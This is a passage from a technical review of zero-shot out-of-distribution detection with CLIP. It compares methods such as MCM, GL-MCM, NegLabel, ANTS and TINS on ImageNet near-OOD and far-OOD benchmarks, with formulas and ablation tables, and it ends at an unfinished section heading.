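An offset that is the same for every class name would do MCM little harm, because it would add about the same amount to all of an image's similarities, and a uniform shift doesn't change the MCM score. It would affect MaxLogit if the amount varied from image to image. MCM is harmed by errors that differ between classes, for example if the vector for "dalmatian" is farther from photographs of dalmatians than the vector for "teapot" is from photographs of teapots.

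*Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection...* argues that better prompts cannot fully remove the gap. It proves that class vectors learned from labelled images are weighted sums of image vectors. A text vector may have a component that no combination of the image vectors can produce. If the part they can produce has length p, the squared distance between the text vector and the learned vector is at least 2(1 − p). For p = 0.8, the distance is at least 0.63, compared with 1.41 for two unit vectors at right angles.

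The proof does only limited damage to the case for text-based detection. The component of a class name's vector that the images cannot produce is at right angles to all of them, so it adds nothing to their similarities. It only reduces every image's similarity to that class name by the same factor, which matters when the factor varies between classes. If the images together cover all 512 dimensions, as a large and varied collection may, p is 1 and the lower bound is zero. The theorem then doesn't establish that the text vectors are in the wrong place, although they may be.

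The same paper proposes a method that starts from the text vectors and adjusts them with unlabelled test images as they arrive. On ImageNet, it achieved an FPR95 of 12.8% and an AUROC of 97.8% with the usual OOD sets. Vectors learned from images can therefore work better than text alone. But the method also learns what the incoming OOD images look like, so the gain does not isolate the effect of the gap.

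Mismatches between images and text also make some OOD images hard to detect. *DCAC* (2026) reports that some OOD images have unexpectedly high similarity to the text of an ID class despite clear visual differences. By contrast, it attributes overconfident errors in conventional classifiers to shared backgrounds. The mismatch also complicates the choice of negative labels. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) points out that a common method chooses these labels by comparing text with text, whereas CLIP's training compares images with text.

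CLIP also represents the whole picture with one vector, which mixes the objects in the picture, as Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) explain in *GL-MCM*. In one type of CLIP encoder, the last step computes a feature for each region and takes their weighted average. The weights do not depend on the class list, so objects outside the list can contribute as much as those on it. For example, most ImageNet pictures of stretchers also show people. The people shift the vector away from "stretcher", so MCM may reject the picture even though it is ID.

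### Adding local features

GL-MCM, short for Global-Local Maximum Concept Matching, keeps the region features that CLIP normally averages. For CLIP-B/16, these form a grid of 14 by 14 regions. Miyai and colleagues compare every region with all the class names, apply the softmax and take the highest value found in any region. They add this local score to the ordinary one:

GL-MCM = MCM + λ × local score

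The weight λ (unrelated to the threshold in the theorem) is 0.5 for ImageNet, where the main object usually fills much of the image, and 1 for datasets whose images show several objects. A higher weight makes the detector more likely to accept an image because of one small object.

On ImageNet, the combined score reduced average FPR95 from 42.7% to 35.3% and raised AUROC from 90.8% to 91.5%. The local score alone reached an AUROC of only 73.7%, because a single region often shows too little of a large object. On Textures, the combination lowered FPR95 slightly but also lowered AUROC, from 86.1% to 85.5%. The local score also needs a temperature of 1. At 0.01, FPR95 on ImageNet rose to 50.7%, worse than without local features.

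Miyai and colleagues also built tests in which every ID image contained at least one object from outside the list. FPR95 fell from 74.0% to 62.2% on images from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and from 38.9% to 31.1% on Pascal VOC, a similar collection. Replacing CLIP's region features with those of a specialised segmentation model reduced the Pascal VOC figure further, to 16.3%, so the quality of these features matters a great deal.

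Most of this improvement probably comes from ID images. When an image of a small cradle or a crowded stretcher gets a higher score, the threshold can rise without rejecting more than 5% of ID images, and more OOD images then fall below it. GL-MCM helps with hard images indirectly, but it doesn't give the detector a new way to tell a Great Pyrenees from a dalmatian. It can even make an OOD image harder to reject, because one region that resembles a listed class is enough to raise the score.

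On the ImageNet task of OpenOOD v1.5, which includes near-OOD sets, De la Jara and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 60.0% for MCM and 53.1% for GL-MCM. The gain is about as large as the one Miyai and colleagues found, but GL-MCM still accepts more than half of the OOD images. Later methods use local information differently, by comparing sets of image crops with sets of class names.

### MCM's success on its own hard task

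Ming and colleagues reported much better results on a hard task of their own. They chose ten ImageNet classes as the ID list and 20 semantically similar ones as OOD, with pairs such as dog and wolf. MCM had an AUROC of 98.7% and an FPR95 of 5.0%. The image-only baseline was the Mahalanobis score, which measures an image's distance from the average image vector of each class, adjusted for the spread of the vectors. Its AUROC was 85.6% and its FPR95 was 78.3%. MCM also did better when the two lists were swapped, with an AUROC of 98.1% against 89.9%.

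The result is a counterexample to the idea that text matching always fails when classes are related, but it does not show that text is necessary. Ming and colleagues also trained a simple linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors and used its highest softmax value as the score. Its AUROC was 98.3% on the first task and 97.7% on the second, where its FPR95 was slightly lower than MCM's. CLIP's image vectors therefore contained enough information to separate the classes, and much of the 13.1-point difference comes from the weakness of the Mahalanobis score on this task. MCM's practical advantage is that it performs about as well as the linear classifier without needing labelled images.

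In another test, the ID images showed birds in front of land or water, and the OOD images showed similar backgrounds without birds. The Mahalanobis score did best, with an AUROC of 99.6%, compared with 98.4% for MCM and 91.0% for the linear classifier. The classifier had probably learned to rely on the backgrounds in its training images, which MCM avoids because it isn't trained on those images.

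The hard task was also easier than its name suggests. Its ten ID classes, which include a warplane, a frog and a horse, are very different from one another. The 20 OOD classes include a zebra and a timber wolf, but also a starfish, which has no close counterpart among the ID classes. With only ten names, an ID image can be easy to tell apart from the other nine classes, and most OOD images have few chances to match a name by accident.

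MCM did worse with longer lists of class names, even on the same OOD sets. On the four usual sets, its average FPR95 was 0.3% with these ten ID classes, 32.6% with 100 ImageNet classes and 42.7% with all 1,000. The lists differ in content as well as length, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length. But a longer list contains more classes that resemble one another, which lowers the scores of ID images, and it gives each unknown image more names to match.

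## Adding words for things outside the class list

If "jay" is the only bird in the class list, MCM can compare a photograph of a magpie only with "jay" and with names that fit even worse. If the word "magpie" were added, the photograph would match it better, and the detector could then reject the photograph without new training. Choosing the words is difficult because the user does not know in advance what the unknown images will show.

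Esmaeilpour and colleagues' detector took its extra words from a caption it generated for each test image. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, rebuilt this detector with newer language models and tested it on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Its average FPR95 over the four usual OOD sets was 85.2%, about twice MCM's. One reason they give is that captions of ID images also contain words that fit the image but are not on the class list. For example, the word "dog" in the caption of an Alaskan malamute does the same harm as the prompt "a photo of a pet" on a list of pet breeds.

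### NegLabel's distant words

Jiang and colleagues' own method, NegLabel, uses one fixed set of negative labels (words for things outside the class list) for all images. The candidates are tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet. NegLabel compares each candidate's text vector with those of all the class names and keeps the 10,000 words farthest from the list.

NegLabel measures a word's distance from the class list as the 5th percentile of its distances to the class names. For 1,000 classes, this is roughly the distance to the 50th closest name. Using the closest name instead could let a few unusual class names distort the selection. ImageNet includes dozens of birds, so "magpie" is close to the list and NegLabel probably drops it. NegLabel is more likely to keep a word that is close to only one or two class names.

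Let s₁ to s_K be the image's similarities to the class names and n₁ to n_M its similarities to the negative labels. The score is the share of the total that belongs to the class list:

NegLabel = [exp(s₁ / τ) + … + exp(s_K / τ)] / [exp(s₁ / τ) + … + exp(s_K / τ) + exp(n₁ / τ) + … + exp(n_M / τ)]

The temperature τ is 0.01, so only the best matches among the class names and among the added words affect the result much. Unlike MCM, NegLabel adds up the matches with all the class names. One ImageNet photograph shows a husky in a shark costume, and CLIP divides its similarity among "great white shark" and two breeds of sled dog. This lowers the MCM score but not the NegLabel score, because all three names are on the class list. But the benefit of the sum was small on the four usual OOD sets. When Jiang and colleagues replaced it with the single best match, AUROC fell from 93.8% to 93.5%, while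 FPR95 improved slightly, from 28.2% to 27.5%.

The full method divides the negative labels into 100 groups of 100 words, calculates a score for each group and averages the scores. If an ID image matches one negative label, the match lowers only one group's score. Grouping reduced average FPR95 from 28.2% to 25.4%, while MCM's average was 43.9%. With grouping, FPR95 ranged from 1.9% on iNaturalist to 43.6% on Textures. Jiang and colleagues attribute the low rate on iNaturalist to its images of plants, which differ clearly from the animals and foods that make up much of ImageNet.

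### Why distant words may miss a magpie

Suppose "jay" is on the list and "magpie" is not, and the other class names match too poorly to matter. The table uses invented similarities and one group of 100 distant words, each with a similarity of 0.18 to every photograph. The last two columns show the effect of adding one related word, "crow" or "magpie", to the group. From top to bottom, the photographs have similarities of 0.25, 0.23 and 0.27 to "crow" and 0.26, 0.24 and 0.31 to "magpie".

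| Photograph | Similarity to "jay" | Distant words only | With "crow" | With "magpie" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear jay (ID) | 0.30 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.981 |
| Blurred jay (ID) | 0.27 | 0.988 | 0.970 | 0.942 |
| Magpie (hard OOD) | 0.28 | 0.995 | 0.729 | 0.047 |

With only distant words added, the magpie scores higher than the blurred jay. The distant words match all three photographs equally badly, so the ranking depends entirely on the similarity to "jay". Adding either related word puts the magpie below both jays, even though "crow" is the wrong name for it.

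Averaging over groups weakens this effect. If only one of 100 such groups contains "magpie", the average score is 0.986 for the magpie and 0.987 for the blurred jay, so the correct word barely changes their order. Grouping keeps one unlucky match from causing an ID image to be rejected, but it also makes a hard OOD image more difficult to detect when only one word matches it correctly.

Real distant words do not match every image equally. An unknown image may match a few of them because of its background, its colours or an object in the corner. Jiang and colleagues model this by treating each negative label as a separate yes-or-no test. An ID image passes a test with probability p₁ and an OOD image with probability p₂, and a simplified detector rejects images that pass too many of the M tests. If the tests are independent and M is large, the normal approximation gives

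FPR95 ≈ Φ([1.645 √(p₁(1 − p₁)) − √M (p₂ − p₁)] / √(p₂(1 − p₂)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. More words reduce the error if p₂ is greater than p₁, and increase it if p₂ is smaller. Take 10,000 words that each match an ID image 1% of the time. If they match OOD images 2% of the time, FPR95 is practically zero. At 1.2% it is 37%, and at 1.02% it is 92%. Distant words can therefore help with hard images, but only if those images match them somewhat more often than ID images do.

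The independence assumption is unrealistic for 10,000 words, many of which have related meanings, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that performance does not improve indefinitely. They also tested a score that counts only matches with negative labels. Its AUROC was 99.0% on iNaturalist but 62.0% on Places, a collection of scenes, where the negative labels matched ID images nearly as often as OOD images.

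Words farther from ImageNet's class names do not always work better. The 100 farthest words gave an AUROC of 53.2%, close to chance, while 100 random WordNet words gave 90.3%. Jiang and colleagues explain that the most extreme words are also far from the OOD images. With 10,000 words, their selection reached an AUROC of 94.2%, compared with 92.0% for a random selection, but with 50,000 words theirs fell to 92.7%. Much of NegLabel's advantage over MCM seems to come from its broad vocabulary, since even random words reduced FPR95 to 34.7%.

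Knowing the right words does not solve the problem completely. When the negative labels were the actual names of the OOD classes, which no user would have, average FPR95 was still 14.7%, and about a quarter of the images from Places and Textures passed as in-distribution. The prompt template mattered about as much as the choice of labels. NegLabel puts "The nice" before each label, and replacing this with "A photo of a" raised FPR95 from 25.4% to 36.8%.

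### A trained "no" and a language model's look-alikes

Wang and colleagues' CLIPN needs no word for the unknown object. It compares the image with both "a photo of a jay" and "a photo without a jay". The original CLIP cannot do this reliably because it tends to ignore the negation, so Wang and colleagues add a second text encoder for "no" prompts. This encoder starts as a copy of CLIP's text encoder, and they train it on image-caption pairs while leaving CLIP's image encoder unchanged.

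The training uses the fact that a caption becomes false for its own image when "without" is added, but is usually true for other images. For a photograph of a dog, "a photo without a dog" is wrong and "a photo without a teapot" is right. A second training objective moves each "no" prompt away from the ordinary prompt with the same content. If s is the image's similarity to the ordinary prompt for a class and n its similarity to the "no" prompt, the probability that the class is absent is

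p_no = exp(n / τ) / [exp(s / τ) + exp(n / τ)]

CLIPN's simpler decision rule finds the best-matching class and rejects the image if p_no for that class is above one half. The other rule uses all the classes' "no" probabilities to reduce the ordinary class probabilities and gives the remainder to an extra OOD class. Neither rule needs a threshold chosen from ID images.

This approach is attractive for the magpie, because the detector only has to recognise that the bird is not a jay. But the training rewards such fine distinctions as weakly as CLIP's does, because most of the other captions describe something completely different. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison on the four usual OOD sets, CLIPN had an average FPR95 of 31.1%, better than MCM and worse than NegLabel.

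EOE, a method from 2024, has a language model write the negative labels. According to *ANTS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), it generates names of classes that look similar to the ID classes. For "jay", the model might well suggest "magpie", which NegLabel probably discards. EOE does not use the test images, so it has to produce look-alikes for the whole list. It also uses different prompts for near-OOD and far-OOD tasks. Zhu and colleagues criticise this because a user rarely knows which kind of image will arrive.

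### Do distant words help on near-OOD images?

Zhu and colleagues argue that NegLabel inherently overlooks near-OOD images because it selects words far from the ID classes. The magpie example makes this claim plausible, since distant words cannot separate jays from magpies if they match both equally badly.

Their own results contradict that version. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the ID list and SSB-hard and NINCO as near-OOD sets, distant words worked best. AUROC was 60.1% for MCM, which adds no words, 66.9% for EOE, which adds look-alikes for every class, and 76.9% for NegLabel, which adds distant words. Despite its higher AUROC, EOE had a worse FPR95 than MCM, 82.9% against 79.0%.

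NegLabel and MCM also differ in temperature, prompt and treatment of the class names, so the 16.8-point difference between them cannot be attributed to the added words alone. NegLabel sums over the class names, which may help particularly on ImageNet, where many ID images match several similar breeds or species. Higher scores for those images would allow a higher threshold, as with GL-MCM. But the sum also depends on the negative labels to be useful, because without them the numerator and denominator would be equal and every image would score 1.

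Jiang and colleagues had already found an improvement on smaller tasks with related classes. With 100 ImageNet classes as the ID list and ten others as OOD, NegLabel reduced FPR95 from 60.0% to 40.2%. On the easier task with ten ID classes and 20 similar OOD classes, MCM's FPR95 was already low, and NegLabel reduced it only from 6.0% to 5.1%.

Adding words distant in meaning from the class names helps detect both near- and far-OOD images, but NegLabel, which uses such words, still accepted about two in three near-OOD images as in-distribution. Its FPR95 was 68.2% on Zhu and colleagues' near-OOD sets, compared with 27.3% on far-OOD sets.

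### How ANTS chooses its words

ANTS, which Zhu and colleagues published in September 2025, uses the test images to decide which words to add. It starts with NegLabel's words and then repeats the following steps as batches of images arrive:

1. It sets aside images with a NegLabel score of at least 0.9, which are probably ID. Of the rest, it stores the half with the lowest scores as likely OOD images.
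2. A multimodal language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, describes each stored image in fewer than eight words. The prompt forbids the name of the ID class that CLIP predicted. One resulting description is "A boat on water under a cloudy sky."
3. ANTS counts how often CLIP has assigned earlier test images to each ID class and selects the 8% of classes with the highest counts, or 80 of ImageNet's 1,000.
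4. For each selected class, the language model receives an image and the class name and suggests five other class names with similar visual features.
5. ANTS calculates one score with the descriptions as negative labels and another with the look-alike names, both with NegLabel's formula, and takes a weighted average.

The weight depends on how well each score rejects the stored images. If the stored images score a on average with the descriptions and b with the look-alikes, the weight of the description score is (1 − a) / [(1 − a) + (1 − b)]. For example, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, the description score gets two thirds of the weight.

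If many images of magpies arrive and CLIP assigns them to "jay", that class moves up the ranking and the language model may suggest "magpie". The multimodal model may also recognise the bird directly, so part of the improvement may come from that model's own knowledge rather than from better use of CLIP. Zhu and colleagues found that larger multimodal models did better than smaller ones on near-OOD images but about as well on far-OOD images.

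Their ablation, which switches parts of the method on and off, separates the contributions of the words:

| Negative labels | Near-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| NegLabel's distant words | 68.2% | 27.3% |
| Descriptions of test images, without selecting likely OOD images | 74.5% | 43.9% |
| Descriptions of likely OOD images | 73.7% | 19.2% |
| Look-alikes for all ID classes | 74.4% | 53.8% |
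| Look-alikes for the most frequently matched classes | 63.1% | 23.4% |
| Descriptions and look-alikes, equal weights | 62.1% | 21.7% |
| Full method | 61.0% | 15.4% |

Descriptions of likely OOD images help on far-OOD sets but make near-OOD detection worse than with NegLabel. A short description such as "a black and white bird on a branch" can fit an ID image just as well. The improvement on near-OOD sets comes from look-alike names, but only when ANTS restricts them to the selected classes. Close words are therefore not always better than distant ones.

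ANTS selects classes by counting all earlier test images, including ID images, which is a weakness that a benchmark may not reveal. In ImageNet's test data, every ID class has the same number of images, so an unusually high count for one class probably includes OOD images. But if a wildlife camera mostly photographs deer, "deer" would have the highest count whether or not any unknown animals resembled deer.

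### False negative labels

Adding look-alikes for all classes does badly because many of them are false negative labels, which are added words that also match ID images. For example, "dog" matches an image of a malamute. Even a correct name for something outside the list can have this effect. In the invented example, "magpie" lowered the score of the blurred jay from 0.988 to 0.942. That drop is worth accepting if the test images include magpies. If the unknown images are all mushrooms, the word lowers the jays' scores without helping to detect the mushrooms. Adding look-alikes for 1,000 classes lowers the scores of most ID images, while the OOD images may resemble only a few of the classes.

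NegLabel tries to avoid words that describe ID images by selecting words whose text vectors are far from those of the class names. Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* that two words can have related meanings even when their text vectors are far apart, so some of the 10,000 selected words may still describe ID images. Their method estimates the combined contribution of these words and subtracts it, without identifying them individually.

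They treat the vocabulary as a mixture in which a share π of the words is related to the ID classes and the rest is not. For any image, let A be the average of exp(similarity / temperature) over the whole vocabulary and R the average over the related words. The average over the unrelated words is then

(A − πR) / (1 − π)

This quantity replaces the contribution of the negative labels in the denominator. Peng and colleagues set π to 0.5. They estimate A from 12,000 words in dense regions of the text space, and R from copies of the class names' vectors with a little random noise added. They also prove that the expected error of the estimate, measured on the logarithm of the score, shrinks as the two samples grow. The proof assumes random samples from the true distributions, but neither the selected words nor the noisy copies meet that assumption.

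On the four usual OOD sets, the method reduced NegLabel's average FPR95 from 25.4% to 22.4%. Peng and colleagues did not test it on near-OOD sets. The gain may come more from the different choice of words than from subtracting R. The noise changes each similarity by only about 0.001, so R is almost proportional to the sum over class names already in the numerator. If the two were exactly proportional, subtracting R would not change the order of the images within a group of words, as long as the denominator stayed positive.

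### Learning negative labels from images

*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* criticises comparing candidate words with the names of the ID classes. Its method, InterNeg, instead measures how far each word is from images of those classes. During testing, it also converts images that are very probably OOD into additional negative labels.

Modality inversion converts an image vector into a text vector that need not correspond to any real word. The detector adds an invented word to the prompt "a photo of" and adjusts the numbers that represent the word until the prompt's text vector is close to the image vector. An image of a magpie can therefore get its own negative label without anyone supplying the word "magpie".

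*TINS* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a near-OOD AUROC of 82.2% and an FPR95 of 65.4% for InterNeg. NegLabel had 75.2% and 69.5%, slightly worse than in the ANTS experiments. InterNeg's AUROC is 7.0 points higher than NegLabel's, but its FPR95 is only 4.1 points lower, which suggests that some ID images still score very low and force the threshold down.

TINS starts from this problem. A detector that learns from apparently unknown images will sometimes select a difficult ID image by mistake. If it turns a blurred jay into a negative label, later jays may match that label and get lower scores. TINS therefore adds a penalty to the inversion. For a text vector t, an image vector v and the average image vectors μ₁ to μ_C of the C ID classes, it minimises

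1 − cos(t, v) + 0.3 × the average of 1 + cos(t, μ_c) over all classes

The first part keeps the new label close to the image, and the second, a penalty, moves it away from the ID classes. With 1,000 classes, the jay class contributes only a thousandth of the average, so the penalty alone does little to keep a label away from jays in particular. TINS also discards a label if, for any class, the label is at least as similar to the class's average image as the class's own name is. This rule can exclude a label learned from a blurred jay, but it may also exclude one learned from a magpie.

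On the near-OOD sets, TINS reduced FPR95 to 57.9%, while AUROC rose only to 82.7%. This fits the idea that the method mainly helps low-scoring ID images. In the ablation on the four usual OOD sets, the penalty mattered less than it does in the paper's argument. Learning labels without any safeguards gave an FPR95 of 44.3%. Scoring the labels in groups reduced this to 24.0%, shuffling them among the groups reduced it to 9.9%, and adding the penalty reduced it to 6.7%.

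### Test-time adaptation and the meaning of zero-shot

ANTS, InterNeg and TINS all use test-time adaptation, which means they change their negative labels in response to the unlabelled images they receive. ANTS uses no labelled ID images, so it counts as zero-shot under the usual definition. But it learns from unlabelled ID and OOD images, while NegLabel and EOE fix their words before the first image arrives. The ImageNet versions of InterNeg and TINS are not zero-shot even under that definition, because they calculate the class averages from 16 labelled images per class, or 16,000 in total.

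The table gives the near-OOD results with ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the ID list. The first four rows come from Zhu and colleagues and the last two from *TINS*.

| Method | Learns from test images | Uses labelled ID images | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | no | no | 60.1% | 79.0% |
| EOE | no | no | 66.9% | 82.9% |
| NegLabel | no | no | 76.9% | 68.2% |
| ANTS | yes | no | 82.2% | 61.0% |
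| InterNeg | yes | yes | 82.2% | 65.4% |
| TINS | yes | yes | 82.7% | 57.9% |

Access to the test images does not guarantee better detection on near-OOD sets. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, AdaNeg, an earlier method that stores the features of likely OOD images, had a far-OOD FPR95 of 17.3%, compared with 27.3% for NegLabel. Its near-OOD FPR95 was 67.5%, almost the same as NegLabel's. An adaptive detector can learn only from the OOD images it finds, and its initial score tends to accept as in-distribution the near-OOD images that would help it most.

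Adaptation also makes an image's score depend on the images that came before it. The same magpie image may pass early in a test and fail after a hundred other magpie images. Most benchmarks favour this kind of learning because they mix the ID images with one OOD set at a time. Yang, Feng and colleagues also tested TINS on the four usual OOD sets one after another without resetting its learned labels. Average FPR95 rose from 6.7% to 14.1%. Keeping a reserve of displaced labels and periodically mixing some back in kept it to 9.6%.

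## Benchmarks for hard images and what they show

ANTS, InterNeg and TINS report near-OOD results on two test sets, SSB-hard and NINCO. Other papers use different sets, whose images are hard for different reasons. The choice of set affects which method looks best. One widely used "hard" test is nearly solved.

### Splitting ImageNet into known and unknown classes

The simplest way to obtain related ID and OOD classes is to split one dataset. Researchers in open-set recognition, an older field with nearly the same goal, did this with small datasets, for example by treating 50 of a dataset's 100 classes as known and the rest as unknown. Miyai and colleagues describe how researchers working on CLIP adopted the idea. The usual OOD sets differ so much in meaning from ImageNet's classes that they may be easy to detect.

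Ming and colleagues drew several class lists from ImageNet, including ImageNet-10, ImageNet-20 and ImageNet-100, each named for its number of classes. Their hard task uses ImageNet-10 as the ID list and ImageNet-20 as the OOD set. MCM already reaches an AUROC of 98.7% on this task, so a better method can raise the score only slightly. In Jiang and colleagues' rerun, NegLabel's FPR95 was only 0.9 points lower than MCM's. If the OOD set consists of ImageNet's 50 validation images per class, it has 1,000 images, and an error rate of 6% has a standard error of about 0.75 points. The 0.9-point difference is then weak evidence that NegLabel is better.

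The short ID list explains much of this. Both methods also had an AUROC of about 99.9% when Jiang and colleagues tested ImageNet-10 against the four usual OOD sets. Their near-OOD test with 100 ID classes was far harder, so a split of ImageNet can be hard if it has enough ID classes.

Noda and colleagues consider the ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20 test saturated because it has so few classes. They also consider another split, ImageNet-Protocol, saturated because its ID and OOD classes are too far apart in meaning. *Vision Also You Need* (2026), which uses a multimodal language model for detection, still relies on ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20 for its near-OOD results.

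### SSB-hard, NINCO and contaminated test sets

SSB-hard and NINCO treat all 1,000 ImageNet classes as ID and take their unknown images from outside them. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes of ImageNet-21K, and Dai and colleagues attribute its difficulty to the small differences between these classes and the ID classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein built NINCO with only 5,879 images, but they inspected each one to make sure that it shows no ImageNet class. OpenOOD v1.5 uses these two sets as near-OOD and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O as far-OOD.

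Before building NINCO, its creators checked a sample of 400 images from each of 11 earlier OOD sets and removed every image that contained an ImageNet object. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), which reuses the remaining images, reports that 2,715 of the 4,400 remained. Of the 400 images sampled from each set, 208 remained from SSB-hard, 288 from Textures and only 153 from Places.

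Rozumnyi and colleagues also measured how much this contamination affects the results. They used EVA02-L, a large conventional classifier trained on ImageNet, with whichever of 21 detection scores worked best on each set. Average FPR95 over the 11 sets fell from 22.6% on the full sets to 12.2% on the cleaned samples. On Places it fell from 25.3% to 9.2%, so most of the apparent errors there probably came from images of listed classes. On SSB-hard it fell from 33.1% to 24.0%, and only one other cleaned set was harder.

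However, some of the removed images were not typical ID images. If all of them had been, the detector would have accepted about 95% of them. They made up 48% of the SSB-hard sample, so that alone would have raised FPR95 on the full set to about 46%. The measured FPR95 was 33.1%, which implies that the detector accepted at most about 43% of the removed images. In many of them, the listed object is probably small or in the background, like the dog in the scene with the shark. These images are ID under the class-list definition, but a detector that scores the whole picture may still reject them.

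The NINCO results show that contamination is not the main reason why MCM fails on near-OOD images. With CLIP-B/16 and all 1,000 classes, De la Jara and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 88.7% on SSB-hard and 79.9% on NINCO, which means MCM accepts about four in five NINCO images, all of which people have checked individually. On the far-OOD sets, FPR95 was 31.9% for iNaturalist, 43.7% for OpenImage-O and 59.5% for Textures.

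The same images are much easier to detect with a shorter class list. When De la Jara and colleagues used ImageNet-200, a list of 200 ImageNet classes, MCM's FPR95 fell to 61.1% on SSB-hard and 53.3% on NINCO. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average near-OOD AUROC rose from 68.9% with the full list to 84.6% with 200 classes. Whether images are near-OOD therefore depends on the class list as well as the images.

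### How Noda and colleagues built their benchmarks

Noda and colleagues point out that detectors are more sensitive to changes in appearance than to changes in class, so a test can be easier than it seems if its ID and OOD images come from different collections. In January 2025, they released three benchmarks that take ID and OOD images from the same sources.

ImageNet-X divides sibling classes in WordNet, such as the dalmatian and the Great Pyrenees, between an ID list and an OOD list. Each list has 500 classes and 25,000 images. The benchmark therefore tests closely related classes without a systematic difference in appearance between the two lists.

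ImageNet-FS-X adds changes of appearance to test full-spectrum ("FS") detection, in which a detector should still accept a listed class when its images look unusual. Earlier full-spectrum tests, including the one in OpenOOD v1.5, add altered images only to the ID side, using ImageNet-C (corrupted images), ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions) and ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs). Noda and colleagues apply the class split of ImageNet-X to these collections too. Both sides therefore contain ordinary photographs, renditions and corrupted images, so an unusual style is no longer a clue that an image is OOD. Each side has about 50,000 images.

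Wilds-FS-X uses two collections from practical applications:

- **iWildCam** contains pictures from wildlife cameras. The ID list has 91 randomly chosen animals, and the OOD side has 90 other animals plus pictures with no animal. Some test images come from camera locations that are absent from the training images.
- **FMoW** contains satellite images of 62 types of buildings and land use, which Noda and colleagues split at random into 31 ID and 31 OOD types. Some test images come from different years than the training images.

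Because classes are assigned to ID or OOD at random, an OOD class may not be closely related to any ID class. But all the classes in each collection are of the same general kind, and the images come from similar cameras or satellites.

### Method rankings change between benchmarks

Noda and colleagues compared nine CLIP-based methods, and the table shows the AUROC of six. "Common" combines iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, and "Hard" combines SSB-hard and NINCO. Both use the full ImageNet class list. NegPrompt learns general negative prompts from 16 labelled images per class, so it is not zero-shot.

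| Method | Common | Hard | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X | iWildCam | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.5% | 63.7% | 74.3% | 68.8% | 76.4% | 52.8% |
| GL-MCM | 92.1% | 67.4% | 75.4% | 70.8% | 72.5% | 52.9% |
| NegLabel | 94.8% | 70.4% | 72.2% | 68.5% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| EOE | 93.1% | 67.9% | 77.1% | 71.8% | 62.7% | 55.5% |
| CLIPN | 93.8% | 82.5% | 77.1% | 69.8% | 61.6% | 55.9% |
| NegPrompt | 92.7% | 76.9% | 81.0% | 75.1% | 57.6% | 56.3% |

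MCM's AUROC is about 27 points lower on the hard sets than on the common ones, and about 16 points lower on ImageNet-X. ImageNet-X is easier even though its classes are siblings and its images have no telltale differences in appearance. Its ID list has 500 names instead of 1,000, and the split removes many of the names most easily confused with the ID classes. SSB-hard also contains images of listed classes, which lower the AUROC of even a good detector.

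NegLabel leads MCM by 4.3 points on the common sets and 6.7 on the hard ones, but trails it by about two points on ImageNet-X. One likely reason is that NegLabel's distant words rarely name the siblings of ID classes. Its sum over class names may also help less when the split has removed many similar names from the ID list. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found MCM ahead on two other datasets with some classes held out as OOD. On PatternNet, a set of satellite images, near-OOD AUROC was 65.9% for NegLabel and 71.9% for MCM. On a dataset of textures, the scores were 55.0% and 61.8%, respectively.

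On iWildCam, NegLabel leads again. This may be because the dataset includes pictures without animals. These pictures match words for scenery more easily than pictures of unlisted animals match words far from animal names. Noda and colleagues do not report the empty pictures separately, so their results cannot confirm this.

On the hard sets, CLIPN scores 12 points above NegLabel and nearly 19 above MCM. On ImageNet-X, it leads MCM by less than three points and is level with EOE. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues wanted to include CLIPN in their comparison but could not reproduce its published results, so its large lead on the hard sets needs confirmation.

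Bai and colleagues' method, which trains on crops of ID photographs in place of hard OOD images, came last on both the hard sets (60.4%) and ImageNet-X (67.4%). It had only one labelled image per class, because its training takes a lot of compute, while the other trained methods had 16. The comparison therefore doesn't show that training on these crops is a bad idea, but resembling an ID photograph is clearly not enough to make a crop useful for training.

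Rank correlation measures how similarly two benchmarks order the nine methods, with 1 meaning the same order and −1 the reverse. Noda and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 between ImageNet-X and ImageNet-FS-X, which use the same class split. Calculated from their results, the correlation with ImageNet-X is 0.63 for the hard sets and 0.22 for the common sets. For iWildCam it is −0.43. NegPrompt, for example, ranks first on ImageNet-X and last on iWildCam.

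Every method does worse when the images vary in appearance. Noda and colleagues say that methods trained on labelled images lose more than zero-shot methods because they adapt to the style of those images. Their figures support this only weakly. From ImageNet-X to ImageNet-FS-X, the trained methods lose 5.9 points on average and the zero-shot methods lose 5.3, and CLIPN, a zero-shot method, loses the most.

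On the satellite images of FMoW, all nine methods have an AUROC between 51% and 57%, not far above chance. CLIP also classifies these images badly, with an accuracy of 20 to 23% on the 31 ID types, so many ID images do not match their own class name well. The satellite images of PatternNet are easier. On its 19 ID classes, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured an accuracy of 70%, and MCM had a near-OOD AUROC of 71.9%.

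However, better classification does not always improve detection. CoOp learns the wording of the prompts from 16 labelled images per class. Noda and colleagues scored it with the MCM formula, so its results can be compared directly with MCM's. On iWildCam, CoOp raised classification accuracy from 8–15% to about 41% but lowered AUROC from 76.4% to 71.4%. On FMoW, accuracy rose to 38–40% and AUROC rose from 52.8% to 56.4%.

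### A test set made from ImageNet's labelling errors

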